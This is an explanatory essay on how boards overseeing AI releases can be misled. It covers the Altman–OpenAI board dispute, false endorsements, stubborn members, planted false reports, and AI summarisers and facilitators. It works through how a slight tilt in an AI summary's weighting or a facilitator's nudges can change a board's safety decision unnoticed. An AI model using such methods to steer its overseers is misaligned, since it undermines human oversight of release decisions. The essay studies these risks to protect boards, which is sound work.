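Several people later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped fund early on. Piedmont Exedra reported from the 2026 trial that Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman said. Toner, also testifying by video, spoke of "a pattern of behavior", Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI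 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. These statements support the former directors' broader complaint, but none is specifically about the conversations over Toner.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025 that he had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had, at least at one point, expressed support for it. So if Altman told other directors that a colleague wanted her to leave, that could have been true of Sutskever.

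Altman testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to California Insider. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman did not agree, the Mendocino Voice reports.

The board that took over after the dispute hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former board but concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal" (quoted in Thurrott's *Sam Altman Rejoins an Expanded OpenAI Board of Directors*). The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, said the review also found that the former directors acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders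 can't tell what WilmerHale concluded about the alleged misreporting.

Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, replied to Toner and McCauley in *The Economist* in 2024. They rejected the two former directors' account and said they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The suit was about OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the directors.

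The evidence that Altman misreported directors' views consists mainly of Toner's statement and an unnamed source's account. Many articles repeat these claims, but repeating them adds no evidence. Testimony from several former colleagues makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### How well the model fits

If the former directors are right, part of the story resembles a persuasion cascade. Removing a director from a board of six by simple majority would have taken four votes, so Altman would have needed three colleagues to vote with him. Each would presumably have wanted to know what the others thought, and meeting them separately would have let him cite one director's support to the next.

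The main difference is that Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor can't lie. An endorsement in their model comes from a member who has read the report and will vote for the proposal, so it remains convincing when members talk. A sponsor who could invent endorsements might manufacture consensus between the engineer and the lawyer by telling each that the other had read the report and approved. If they believed it, the lawyer's belief would rise to 0.67 and the engineer's to 0.75. Both would then approve without reading the report, and the release would always pass, instead of 45% of the time.

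A Bayesian member who knew the sponsor was willing to lie would ignore such claims, so false endorsements work only on people who trust the sponsor. Unlike a real cascade, they also depend on keeping the members apart. One conversation between the engineer and the lawyer would expose the lie, and the OpenAI directors reportedly discovered the discrepancy this way.

Asking a colleague what they think also takes only a few minutes, whereas the reading cost of 0.2 stood for hours of work on a safety report. If the cost were only 0.01, an overseer would need to be 99% confident before it made sense to skip the check. Members who hear about a colleague's support secondhand should therefore ask the colleague directly, even if they don't suspect anyone of lying. Asking doesn't stop a real cascade, because the engineer will truthfully confirm the endorsement, so the lawyer still has to get hold of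 the report.

We can't tell from this case how often members catch a false endorsement, since nobody hears about the ones that succeed. Comparing notes also works less well when members got their information from the same source. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, and that most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't thought to check the claims with several of the people the memo named, and he said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. Directors who agreed about the memo may have been relying largely on one person's account, although Toner says they had also lost trust in Altman through years of dealing with him themselves.

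## False reports planted in a group with some informed members

Comparing notes protects a board only if its members are willing to revise their opinions. A firm member, called a "stubborn agent" in the literature, never revises theirs. They may hold firm because they know the facts, because they trust nobody else's judgment, or because a persuader has recruited them. Under DeGroot learning, the rest of the board ends up agreeing with them whatever the reason.

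### One member who never moves

Amir and colleagues prove this by tracing opinions back to their source. A member's opinion after any round is an average of the opinions they heard in the round before, which were themselves averages of earlier ones. They pick one of those opinions at random, in proportion to the attention it received, then pick one of the opinions that went into it in the same way, and so on. The trail stops when it reaches the firm member, whose opinion comes from nobody else. If the firm member's opinion can reach everyone, directly or through others, the chance that the trail has not reached the firm member shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, so the firm member's influence weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

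Suppose an ordinary member of the chair-centred board puts the probability that a system is safe at 0.90, and the other four members put it at 0.40. If everyone updates, the board settles at 0.477 and refuses the release. If the member at 0.90 never moves, the chair's estimate rises above 0.5 in the second round and the other three members' estimates do so in the fourth. After ten rounds those three are at 0.67 and still rising towards 0.90. If the chair is instead the one who starts at 0.90 and never moves, the others rise much faster, and all four are at 0.84 after three rounds.

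A firm ordinary member is much less of a danger to a board that votes after one or two rounds. Anchoring members to their starting opinions also helps. On a fully connected board with the same opinions, if the other members always give their starting opinions a weight of one fifth, they settle at 0.62 instead of 0.90. That is still high enough for approval, but the firm member no longer fully determines where the others end up.

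If two firm members disagree, the board never agrees. Members who hear both equally end up halfway between them wherever they started, so the evidence those members brought to the meeting does not affect the outcome.

### A firm account on Twitter

In *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, Hunter and Zaman (2018) estimated how far a firm account could shift opinion on a real social network. A later version uses 27 million tweets from 104,755 people who discussed Brexit, and 3.2 million from 40,456 people who discussed the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. A neural network scored each person's tweets from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Hunter and Zaman treated people near either end of the scale as firm, and calculated where everyone else's opinion should settle given whom they followed and how often those people posted. The calculated opinions had a 0.78 correlation with the measured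 ones, which is good for such a simple model.

They then added one firm account to the model, posting at an average rate, and chose 100 people to follow it. In the Brexit network this moved 1,197 people past the midpoint of the scale, or 1.5% of those who weren't already firm. In the French network it moved 403, or 1.0%. Nobody tried this on real users, and the model assumes that the chosen people would follow the account and weigh its posts the same as anyone else's. The figures also describe Twitter in 2018 and 2019.

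The percentages are small partly because both networks already contained many firm users, who keep the opinions of people around them from shifting much. A board may have no other firm members, so a single one can shift its opinions much further.

Hunter and Zaman also tried an artificial chain of 50 people with firm members of opposite views at its two ends. Adding one firm account with a single follower was enough to put all 50 on that account's side of the midpoint. The best follower was the person next to the opposing firm member, even though that person was no better connected than anyone else in the chain. Weakening the opponent's only link to the group was more effective here than looking for the best-connected member, as a persuader usually does when everybody updates.

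### When the firm members know the truth

In *When Is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2022), the members who never change their beliefs are honest and know the truth, while a persuader sends false reports to their colleagues.

The uninformed members learn from two sources. They receive their own stream of reports, from which they form a belief by Bayes' rule, and they hear their colleagues' beliefs. After each round, member i's belief is

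θ × (belief based on i's own reports) + Σ w_ij × (colleague j's belief)

where θ is the weight on the member's own evidence, w_ij is the weight on colleague j, and all the weights add up to 1. The persuader pays a fixed cost for each member who receives false reports, and gains whenever a member ends up making the wrong decision.

Members can't tell false reports from honest ones, so the effect of the reports depends on whether most of them point to the truth. If honest reports are right 80% of the time, eight of every ten point to the truth. A persuader who adds more than six false reports for every ten honest ones therefore leaves the reports that point to the truth in the minority. Over time, a member's own evidence then makes them certain of the falsehood. Mostagir and colleagues show that everyone eventually learns the truth when there is no persuader.

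A targeted member isn't lost, because they still hear their colleagues. In the long run, the uninformed members' beliefs in the falsehood are

π = (I − W)⁻¹ θγ = θγ + Wθγ + W²θγ + …

where γ is 1 for each targeted member and 0 for everyone else, and W is the table of weights that the uninformed members give to colleagues. The first term is the false evidence a member receives directly, the second is what reaches them through one colleague, the third through two, and so on. Any path that runs into an informed member ends there, since informed members don't pass on falsehoods.

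Suppose a fully connected board of five is judging an unsafe system, and the company sends every uninformed member false reports that the system is safe. Each uninformed member gives their own evidence a weight of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among all five members' opinions, including their own, so each opinion gets 0.14. If one member is informed, the false evidence adds up to 0.3 + 0.168 + 0.094 + …, where each term is the previous one multiplied by 0.56 (4 × 0.14). The sum is 0.3/0.44, or 0.68, which leaves each uninformed member with a belief of 0.32 in the truth.

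A shortcut gives the same answer for any number of informed members. If m members are informed and each of the others ends with a belief x in the truth, then

x = 0.3 × 0 + 0.14m × 1 + 0.14(5 − m)x

because their own evidence contributes nothing to the truth, each informed member contributes 0.14, and each uninformed member contributes 0.14 times x. Solving for x gives 0.14m / (1 − 0.14(5 − m)).

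| Informed members | Calculation | Others' belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.28 / 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.58 |

If each member votes to approve a system they think is more likely safe than not, one informed member is outvoted four to one, and two are outvoted three to two. Three informed members have a majority on their own, and they also convince the other two.

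A stricter standard helps a lot. With one informed member, the other members' confidence that the system is safe never exceeds 68%, so a board that requires 70% would refuse it. In the model, this board would still eventually approve a safe system if everyone were honest, because confidence in it would rise to 100%. But the stricter standard would make it easier for a competitor to block a safe system with false reports of danger.

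### Why mixed reliance can be worst

How easily a board can be misled depends on how much its members rely on their own evidence. Suppose a competitor wants to stop the release of a safe system, and each of the board's five members votes against a release if they think the chance of danger is above one quarter. One member knows the system is safe, and the competitor sends false reports to three of the others.

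| Weight on own evidence | Belief in danger, three targeted members | Belief in danger, fourth uninformed member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

When members give their own evidence very little weight, the informed member's view dominates and nobody is misled. When they rely almost entirely on their own evidence, the false reports convince the three targets but barely influence the fourth member. In between, the targets believe the reports strongly enough, and the fourth member gives their views enough weight, that the competitor wins all four votes by targeting only three members. If each target costs slightly more than a vote is worth, the attack is worthwhile only on this intermediate board.

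Mostagir and colleagues prove that a group with at least one informed member is safe, whatever it costs to target people, if its members rely little enough on their own evidence. They also prove that very self-reliant groups are safer than moderately self-reliant ones, but only for some targeting costs and for people who would act on a falsehood they thought less than 25% likely. If false reports cost nothing to send, the persuader targets everyone, and relying more on one's own evidence always makes the group less safe. Cheap AI-written reports bring overseers closer to this case, although a company may still find it expensive to get its material in front of a board.

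A little scepticism can therefore backfire, although enough scepticism from everybody does protect the group. In an extension of the model, members who doubt their own reports shift weight from them to their colleagues. If the members of the most self-reliant board in the table became doubtful enough to lower the weight on their own reports from 0.70 to 0.30, the fourth member's belief in danger would rise from 0.17 to 0.29, and the competitor would gain a vote.

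A lone sceptic may still be misled. Suppose one ordinary member of a chair-centred board is informed, and the company sends the others false reports that an unsafe system is safe. If another ordinary member ignores those reports completely while the rest keep a weight of 0.3 on theirs, the sceptic still ends with a belief of only 0.25 in the truth, because they hear only the chair, who believes the reports and also hears others who do.

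### How many informed members, and where

A simple rule explains most of what Mostagir and colleagues find about different networks. Suppose members give the same weight to their own evidence as to each person they hear, and the persuader targets every uninformed member. If each of them hears r informed colleagues, their belief in the truth settles at

r / (r + 1)

however many uninformed people they also hear. One informed colleague gives 0.50, three give 0.75, and nine give 0.90.

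When everyone hears everyone, each informed member reaches the whole group, so three are enough to give 0.75 in a group of fifty or of five thousand. Mostagir and colleagues prove a similar result for all sufficiently dense networks. A network of n people meets their definition if the strongest chain of attention from each member to each other member has a strength of at least 1/(n + δ), for some constant δ. The strength of a chain is the product of the weights along it. A fixed number of informed members, which depends on δ but not on n, then protects the group wherever they are in the network.

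This protection depends on people relying less on their own evidence as they hear from more colleagues. In a group of fifty, the equal-weights rule gives a member's own evidence a weight of only 0.02. If everyone instead gave it a weight of 0.3, it would take 22 informed members to bring the others to one half. Overseers who each have a thick briefing file may well give their own evidence that much weight.

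In a sparse network, few people hear any given informed member. The extreme case is a ring in which each person hears only one neighbour and gives half their weight to their own evidence. Belief in the truth is 0.50 for the person who hears an informed member, 0.25 for the next person, and halves again with each further person. A ring therefore needs evenly spaced informed members, in proportion to its size. Several informed members in a row protect the people after them no better than one would.

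On the chair-centred board, which members are informed matters more than how many are. The figures below show members' belief in the truth when they again give 0.3 to their own evidence and split 0.7 equally among the opinions they hear, and the company targets every uninformed member.

| Who is informed | Chair | Uninformed ordinary members |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary member | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Two ordinary members | 0.39 | 0.21 |
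| Three ordinary members | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| The chair alone | Knows the truth | 0.54 |

An informed chair brings all four others past one half, but three informed ordinary members can't do this for the fourth. An informed member can do even less when four uninformed members all hear each other and only one of them hears the informed member. The one who hears the informed member ends at 0.20, and the other three end at 0.07.

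Mostagir and colleagues found a similar contrast when they simulated persuasion in an Indian village, using data on who gave advice to whom among 144 people. One informed villager with seven connections made any persuasion unprofitable. When the informed villager had two connections instead, the persuader did best by targeting 67 people and misled everyone else in the village but three. The average belief in the falsehood was only 0.53, so a small change could have kept many of them from being misled. When villagers were easier to sway, two well-placed informed people protected the village, but five badly placed ones didn't.

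### Listening less precisely

As a remedy, Amir and colleagues propose that members ignore small differences of opinion. In their first version, called ε-DeGroot, a member keeps their earlier opinion if it is within a tolerance ε of the average they hear. Otherwise, they move their opinion toward that average only until it is within ε.

On a fully connected board with one firm member at 0.90 and four others at 0.40, the average is 0.50, so a tolerance of 0.1 is just enough for the four to stay at 0.40. The board refuses the release. If the firm member claimed to be certain, the others would rise no higher than 0.50.

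*Granular DeGroot dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2025) is the published version. Its members hold opinions only in fixed steps, such as tenths. They round each opinion they hear to the nearest step, take the average, and round the result, with ties going to the step closer to their current opinion. With steps of 0.1, the four members on the same board move from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, then stop because the next average, 0.74, rounds back to 0.70. They never fully adopt the firm member's opinion, but the board still approves.

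Rounding also removes any mishearing smaller than half a step, so rounding to steps of 0.1 removes the errors of 0.01 that accumulate under plain averaging.

The guarantee applies to large networks in which nobody has too many connections and the number of people within a given distance of anyone grows slowly with that distance. Starting opinions must be independent and right on average. If the steps are fine enough, it is very probable that everyone beyond a certain distance from any firm member ends up close to the truth. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated grid of 10,000 people and one firm member. With steps of 0.01, the firm member's influence stayed within a limited area after many thousands of rounds. Under plain averaging, it kept spreading.

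People inside that area get no protection, and on a board of five everyone is close to the firm member. Members also learn the truth only approximately. Finer steps make the learning more accurate but let the firm member influence people farther away, and the rule behaves more like plain averaging as the steps shrink.

The rule has another drawback if the firm member is right. Suppose four members think an unsafe system is safe with probability 0.60, and an informed member holds firm at 0.10. The average is 0.50, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the four don't move, and they approve the system. Plain averaging would have brought them all to 0.10. Sparse networks work best for Amir and colleagues, who want to limit the influence of firm members, while dense networks work best for Mostagir and colleagues, who want firm members to be heard. A board would have to know which kind of firm member it has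 before choosing between sparse and dense networks.

### Informed or captured?

A member's certainty is poor evidence that they are informed. Hunter and Zaman identified users with firm opinions by how extreme their tweets were, which doesn't show whether those users were right. An informed overseer and one captured by a company can each repeat one view at every meeting and refuse to compromise.

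A firm member who argues against the company's interest deserves more weight than one who argues for it, unless a competitor could have captured them. Suppose a board thinks a system is safe with probability 0.40, and a firm member is equally likely to be informed or captured by the company. An informed member says what is true, and a captured one always says that the system is safe. If the member says "safe", the probability of safety rises only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57. If the member says "unsafe", they must be informed, and the board should refuse.

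The board can also ask members for their reasons. An informed member should be able to point to a test result that a colleague can check, and to say what result would change their mind. A captured member may have an answer prepared, but a false claim about a test is risky if someone else can rerun the test. But some knowledge is hard to check, such as an engineer's sense that a model behaves oddly, so a board that insists on proof will sometimes ignore the only member who is right.

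If the board can't tell, it can still limit the damage by protecting the other members' own evidence. On the fully connected board with a weight of 0.3 on own evidence, one captured firm member leaves the others with a belief of 0.68 in the truth if their own reports are honest. This mirrors the earlier case, where one informed member left them at 0.32 when their reports were false. With two captured members, their belief is 0.52, which is barely enough. But if the company that captured the firm member also floods the others with false reports, and nobody on the board is informed, their belief in the truth falls to zero.

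## One AI assistant that summarises the group's views back to it

A board member whose opinion never changes gradually brings the others round to it, because they keep hearing it. An AI assistant that summarises the board's discussion also reaches everyone, but its summary changes as the members' opinions do. If members take the summary into account, the next summary will include opinions that the last one helped to form.

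*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback by adding an AI aggregator to DeGroot learning. The aggregator combines the group's opinions into one output, which the members then read. Whether it helps depends on whose opinions it draws on, how much members rely on it and how fast it updates.

### Two equations instead of one

In each round, the AI's output a and each member's opinion p_i change as follows:

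a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ α_i p_i(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i) Σ T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

The training weights α_i add up to 1, and each is the share of the AI's material that comes from one member. Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind a system trained on what a whole population writes, where some groups write more than others. On a board, the weights describe how much of the summary reflects each member.

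The refresh parameter ρ is the share of the AI's old output that it keeps each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. The reliance β_i is the share of attention that member i gives to the AI, and the rest goes to colleagues in the usual proportions.

In the first round, members hear only each other, while the AI forms its first output from their starting opinions. The AI affects members from the second round. A group that would reach agreement without the AI still does so with it, as long as everyone keeps giving some weight to their colleagues' opinions.

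The learning gap is the distance between the group's final opinion and the plain average of all the members' private signals, which here are their starting opinions. An AI that shrinks the gap improves learning if the signals are equally informative.

### The chair-centred board with an assistant

Suppose each member of the chair-centred board has a reliance of 0.3, the refresh parameter is 0.5, and the AI gives all five members equal weight. The chair again starts at 0.90 and the others at 0.40, so the best estimate is 0.50. Without the AI, the board settled at 0.592.

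| Round | AI's summary | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.566 |
| Limit | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The AI's first summary is exactly right. By the time the AI updates it, the other members have heard the chair and moved to 0.65, so the average opinion is 0.62 and the summary rises to 0.56. The AI has counted the chair's opinion again through the people who repeated it, as the chair did in the case without an AI.

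The chair's influence weight can be calculated in two steps. The first finds how much each opinion held after round 1 counts in the end. Let A be the weight of the AI's first output, C that of the chair's opinion and M that of each other member's, on a scale where C + 4M = 1. As before, a weight is the sum of what everyone who uses the opinion passes on. The AI keeps half of its own output and the members give it 0.3 of their attention, so A = 0.5A + 0.3, which gives A = 0.6. If α is the chair's training weight, then

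C = 0.5 × 0.6α + 0.7 × (C/5 + 4M/2)

Replacing 4M with 1 − C gives C = (0.35 + 0.3α)/1.21.

The second step goes back to the starting opinions. The chair's makes up a share α of the AI's first output, one fifth of the chair's own opinion after round 1 and half of each other member's. Dividing by the total weight of 1.6,

chair's influence weight = (0.6α + C/5 + (1 − C)/2) / 1.6

| | No AI | AI weights members equally | AI draws only on the chair |
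|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's training weight, α | – | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | – | 0.339 | 0.537 |
| Calculation | 5/13 | (0.120 + 0.398)/1.6 | (0.600 + 0.339)/1.6 |
| Chair's influence weight | 0.385 | 0.324 | 0.587 |
| Board settles at | 0.592 | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| Learning gap | 0.092 | 0.062 | 0.193 |

An even-handed AI therefore removes about a third of the gap, and one that draws only on the chair doubles it. The AI has no effect on the gap when the chair's training weight is 0.385, which is the chair's influence without any AI. If an assistant works from a transcript in which the chair does 40% of the talking, its summaries could easily make the board slightly worse.

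These settings can't make influence equal. Even if the AI left the chair out of its summary, the chair's weight would fall only to 0.258, because members still give 70% of their attention to conversations that run through the chair.

Slower updating strengthens the effect of whatever training weights the AI has.

| Refresh parameter | Chair's influence weight, equal training weights | Chair's influence weight, AI draws only on the chair |
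|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fast) | 0.349 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.324 | 0.587 |
| 0.9 (slow) | 0.250 | 0.835 |

A slow AI keeps repeating its first summary, which it made before the board members had heard one another. This is useful if that summary was fair and harmful if it wasn't. The fastest AI rewrites its summary from the latest discussion alone, so it mostly repeats what the board has just said.

### Why fast updating is fragile

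The board's weights are easy to choose because we know who listens to whom. Designers of a system for a large population don't know this, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for weights that work across many possible networks. They consider a majority and a minority whose members mostly hear their own group. Without an AI, the majority has more influence than its size justifies, because its opinions circulate among more people before they reach the minority.

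A choice of training weights counts as a robust improvement if it shrinks the learning gap at every level of segregation within a given range, however much each group relies on the AI. The main theorem establishes a threshold for the refresh parameter. If the AI updates more slowly than this threshold, some range of training weights is a robust improvement, but if it updates faster, no range is, however narrow.

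Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, people are 50 times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, and the refresh parameter is 0.5. If the majority hardly uses the AI, the AI helps only if it takes less than 11% of its material from the majority. Above that, minority members who use it hear so much of the majority's opinion that they pass on too little of their own information. If instead the majority relies on the AI almost entirely and the minority ignores it, the AI helps only if it takes more than 91% from the majority, because otherwise the majority's own information would fade, so no single share works in both cases.

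With a refresh parameter of 0.99, any majority share between about 59% and 67% works in both cases and at every level of segregation from 5 to 50. As the parameter approaches 1, the group's final opinion approaches the AI's first output, and who listens to whom stops mattering.

The proof shows that, to update slowly enough, the AI would always have to keep at least half of its old output each round. In this example, the threshold is about 98%. It is this high partly because the theorem covers both groups that ignore the AI almost completely and groups that use almost nothing else. A board is much closer to the case where the two-group network and each group's reliance on the AI are known and fixed. For that case, Acemoglu and colleagues show that some range of training weights always helps, however fast the AI updates.

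### Too much weight on the majority or the minority

If both groups rely on the AI equally, an AI that leans heavily towards the majority always widens the learning gap, and the gap grows with segregation. This holds for any majority training weight above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority. If the majority is twice as large, the threshold is 80%.

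An AI that leans towards the minority is harder to judge. In the next example, the majority is again twice as large as the minority, so its fair share of influence is 67%. The AI takes only 40% of its material from the majority, everyone's reliance is 0.1, and the refresh parameter is 0.5.

| How much likelier links are within a group | Majority's influence without the AI | Majority's influence with the AI |
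|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 67% | 62% |
| 5 times | 76% | 66% |
| 20 times | 79% | 58% |
| 50 times | 80% | 51% |

The AI improves learning at 5 and 20 times, where it offsets the majority's excess influence. In a fully mixed group there is nothing to offset, so the extra weight on the minority only distorts the result. In a very segregated group, the two sides hear so little from each other that the AI becomes the main link between them, and its extra weight on the minority decides the outcome. A designer who wants to protect a minority therefore needs to know how segregated the group is.

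### A separate assistant for each topic

Different members usually know about different things. Acemoglu and colleagues model this with two topics, and only one group has information about each. They compare a single AI that uses the same training weights for both topics with two AIs, one for each topic, each drawing only on the group that knows about it.

The separate AIs shrink the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI, provided that each group relies more on the AI for its own topic than the other group does. A single AI is worse than the separate ones on at least one topic. On each topic, the gap equals the influence of the group that knows nothing about it. With a single AI, each group has the same influence on both topics, so the two gaps add up to 1. With separate AIs, they add up to less than 1.

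On the chair-centred board, one ordinary member might be the only person who understands the test results, and another the only one who understands the incident plan. Each normally has an influence weight of 0.154. With the earlier settings, a separate AI for each topic that drew only on that topic's expert would raise the expert's weight to 0.575 on their own topic. A single AI that drew equally on both experts would give each a weight of 0.315 on both topics, including the one they don't understand.

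Part of the advantage comes from assuming that the separate AIs already draw on the right people. On a real board, somebody has to decide who the expert is, and a persuader would want to influence that decision.

### Who sets the weights

The AI in this model mixes members' opinions in fixed proportions. It has no aims of its own and adds nothing, so only whoever sets the proportions can use it to persuade the group. That could be the company that supplies the assistant, or a secretary who decides which notes and documents go into it.

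A small tilt in the AI's summary may be enough to change the board's decision. When an ordinary member started at 0.90 and everyone else at 0.40, the board settled at 0.477 and refused the release. With an AI that gives each member's view 20% of the weight, the board settles at 0.485 and still refuses. If the AI instead gives the member who started at 0.90 a weight of 27% and divides the rest equally, the board settles at 0.502 and approves. This happens without anyone lobbying a member, and few readers would notice that one colleague's view took up 27% of a page of prose instead of 20%.

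Members in the model also rely on the AI to a fixed degree, whatever it produces. Real overseers would probably trust it less after seeing it misstate their position. But even with a reliance of 0.1, an AI that draws only on the chair raises the chair's influence weight from 0.385 to 0.475.

The formula for influence weights holds for a group of any size, including a board of five. But the results on majorities and minorities describe average patterns in large populations over the long run, though opinions on the example board are already close to their limit by the third round.

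The biggest simplification is that the AI outputs a number. A written summary can leave out a member's reasons or attribute to them a view they don't hold. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) calls these faults inclusion bias and hallucination bias. A member can easily spot a view wrongly attributed to them, but a colleague can't tell from the summary alone that something is missing. Acemoglu and colleagues leave experiments on training weights to future work, so evidence about real summaries has to come from elsewhere.

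### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on political and social questions with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge.

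*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains how the system works. Up to five people each write an opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as ranked-choice votes and shows the group the top statements. The participants rank them, criticise the winner, and receive revised statements to rank again.

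In this experiment, the system's first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them. After the critiques, the system tended to give the minority more than its proportional weight, perhaps because people who disagree with a draft have more to say about it.

The procedure avoids much of the feedback in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Participants never talk to each other directly, so the system bases its first statements on opinions that nobody else in the group has influenced. Feedback begins with the critiques, since people then respond to something the system wrote.

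It also has an openly stated rule for counting the predicted votes, which is its equivalent of the training weights. Tessler and colleagues note that someone could change this rule to amplify a minority. The rules tried in an earlier version of the system ranged from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) likewise scores statements by how well they fit the least satisfied participant, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines which voting rule the machine should use and whether 16 candidate statements are enough. A board that used such a system would at least have a written rule to argue about, which it wouldn't get from an ordinary chatbot's summary.

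But a fair rule can still produce an unfair result if the system predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Tessler and colleagues point out that this could happen to people who struggle to put their views into words, or who come from groups underrepresented in the training data. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. This would take a board of five a few minutes.

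### Minority views in ordinary summaries

General-purpose language models summarise minorities' views somewhat less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 models that summarised Americans' written opinions. For two questions, the researchers gave the models 1,000 opinions and scored how well each summary captured each person's view, on a scale from 0 to 1.

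People who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on an open question about how AI changes people's lives. When software picked out unusual opinions instead, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. The gap was close to zero for randomly chosen opinions, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the difference. These gaps are modest but not trivial, given that the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. The scores are approximate because the model that produced them, which was trained on human ratings, agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48).

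The people who felt they were in a minority often sounded unsure, and the researchers think this made their views easier to overlook. An overseer with a vague worry about a system writes with similar hesitation. Five opinions are far easier to summarise than a thousand, but a summary might still reduce a hesitant objection to half a sentence.

Readers can also discount a view that the AI includes in its text. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one condition, an AI paraphrased the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own counterarguments to hide who had written them. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored. Anonymity protected the junior, but it also hid the fact that a colleague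 held the objection, which was the reason to take it seriously.

### Assistants that draw people out

The strongest evidence in favour of AI assistants comes from a task in which each group member holds different facts. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. The private facts made a different candidate look best to each member, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them.

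Some groups had an AI that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The AI did not have the right answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

Of the six facts about the right candidate that only one member knew, groups with a shared AI revealed an average of 2.3 and groups without an AI revealed 1.7, so most still never came up. Members with a private AI repeated commonly known facts about half as often as those without one, after adjusting for how much each group discussed.

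*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which groups with an AI facilitator also shared more information but were no more likely to choose the best option. The AI in the later experiment challenged early agreement as well as collecting facts, which may explain the better result, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

In both experiments the assistant was there only to help the discussion, but an assistant can also influence a group's decision without being asked to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators, including one that mainly summarised, did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that went to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. These shifts come from an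 exploratory analysis, so their exact size is uncertain.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone. However, participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators moved the outcome. Overseers' satisfaction with an assistant is therefore a poor way to check it. A better way is for each member to write down their opinion before the meeting and compare it with what the summary attributes to them. The board that settled at 0.477 was less than 5.5 points short of approving the release.

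## AI voices that appear to agree, in experiments and in one incident

When one AI assistant summarises a board's views, the members know that the summary comes from a single system. It is harder for them to tell how many independent opinions they are hearing when the board consults several AI systems or when AI agents join its discussions. If three systems give the same answer but tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion, even though they look like three separate advisers.

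### Advice from one, three and five AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 online workers advice from one, three or five AIs. Each worker made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The workers first answered alone, then read each AI's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time on average, and each AI was right 70% of the time.

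The AIs were simpler than current chatbots. Each was a decision tree, a small program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o put the reasons for each tree's prediction into words.

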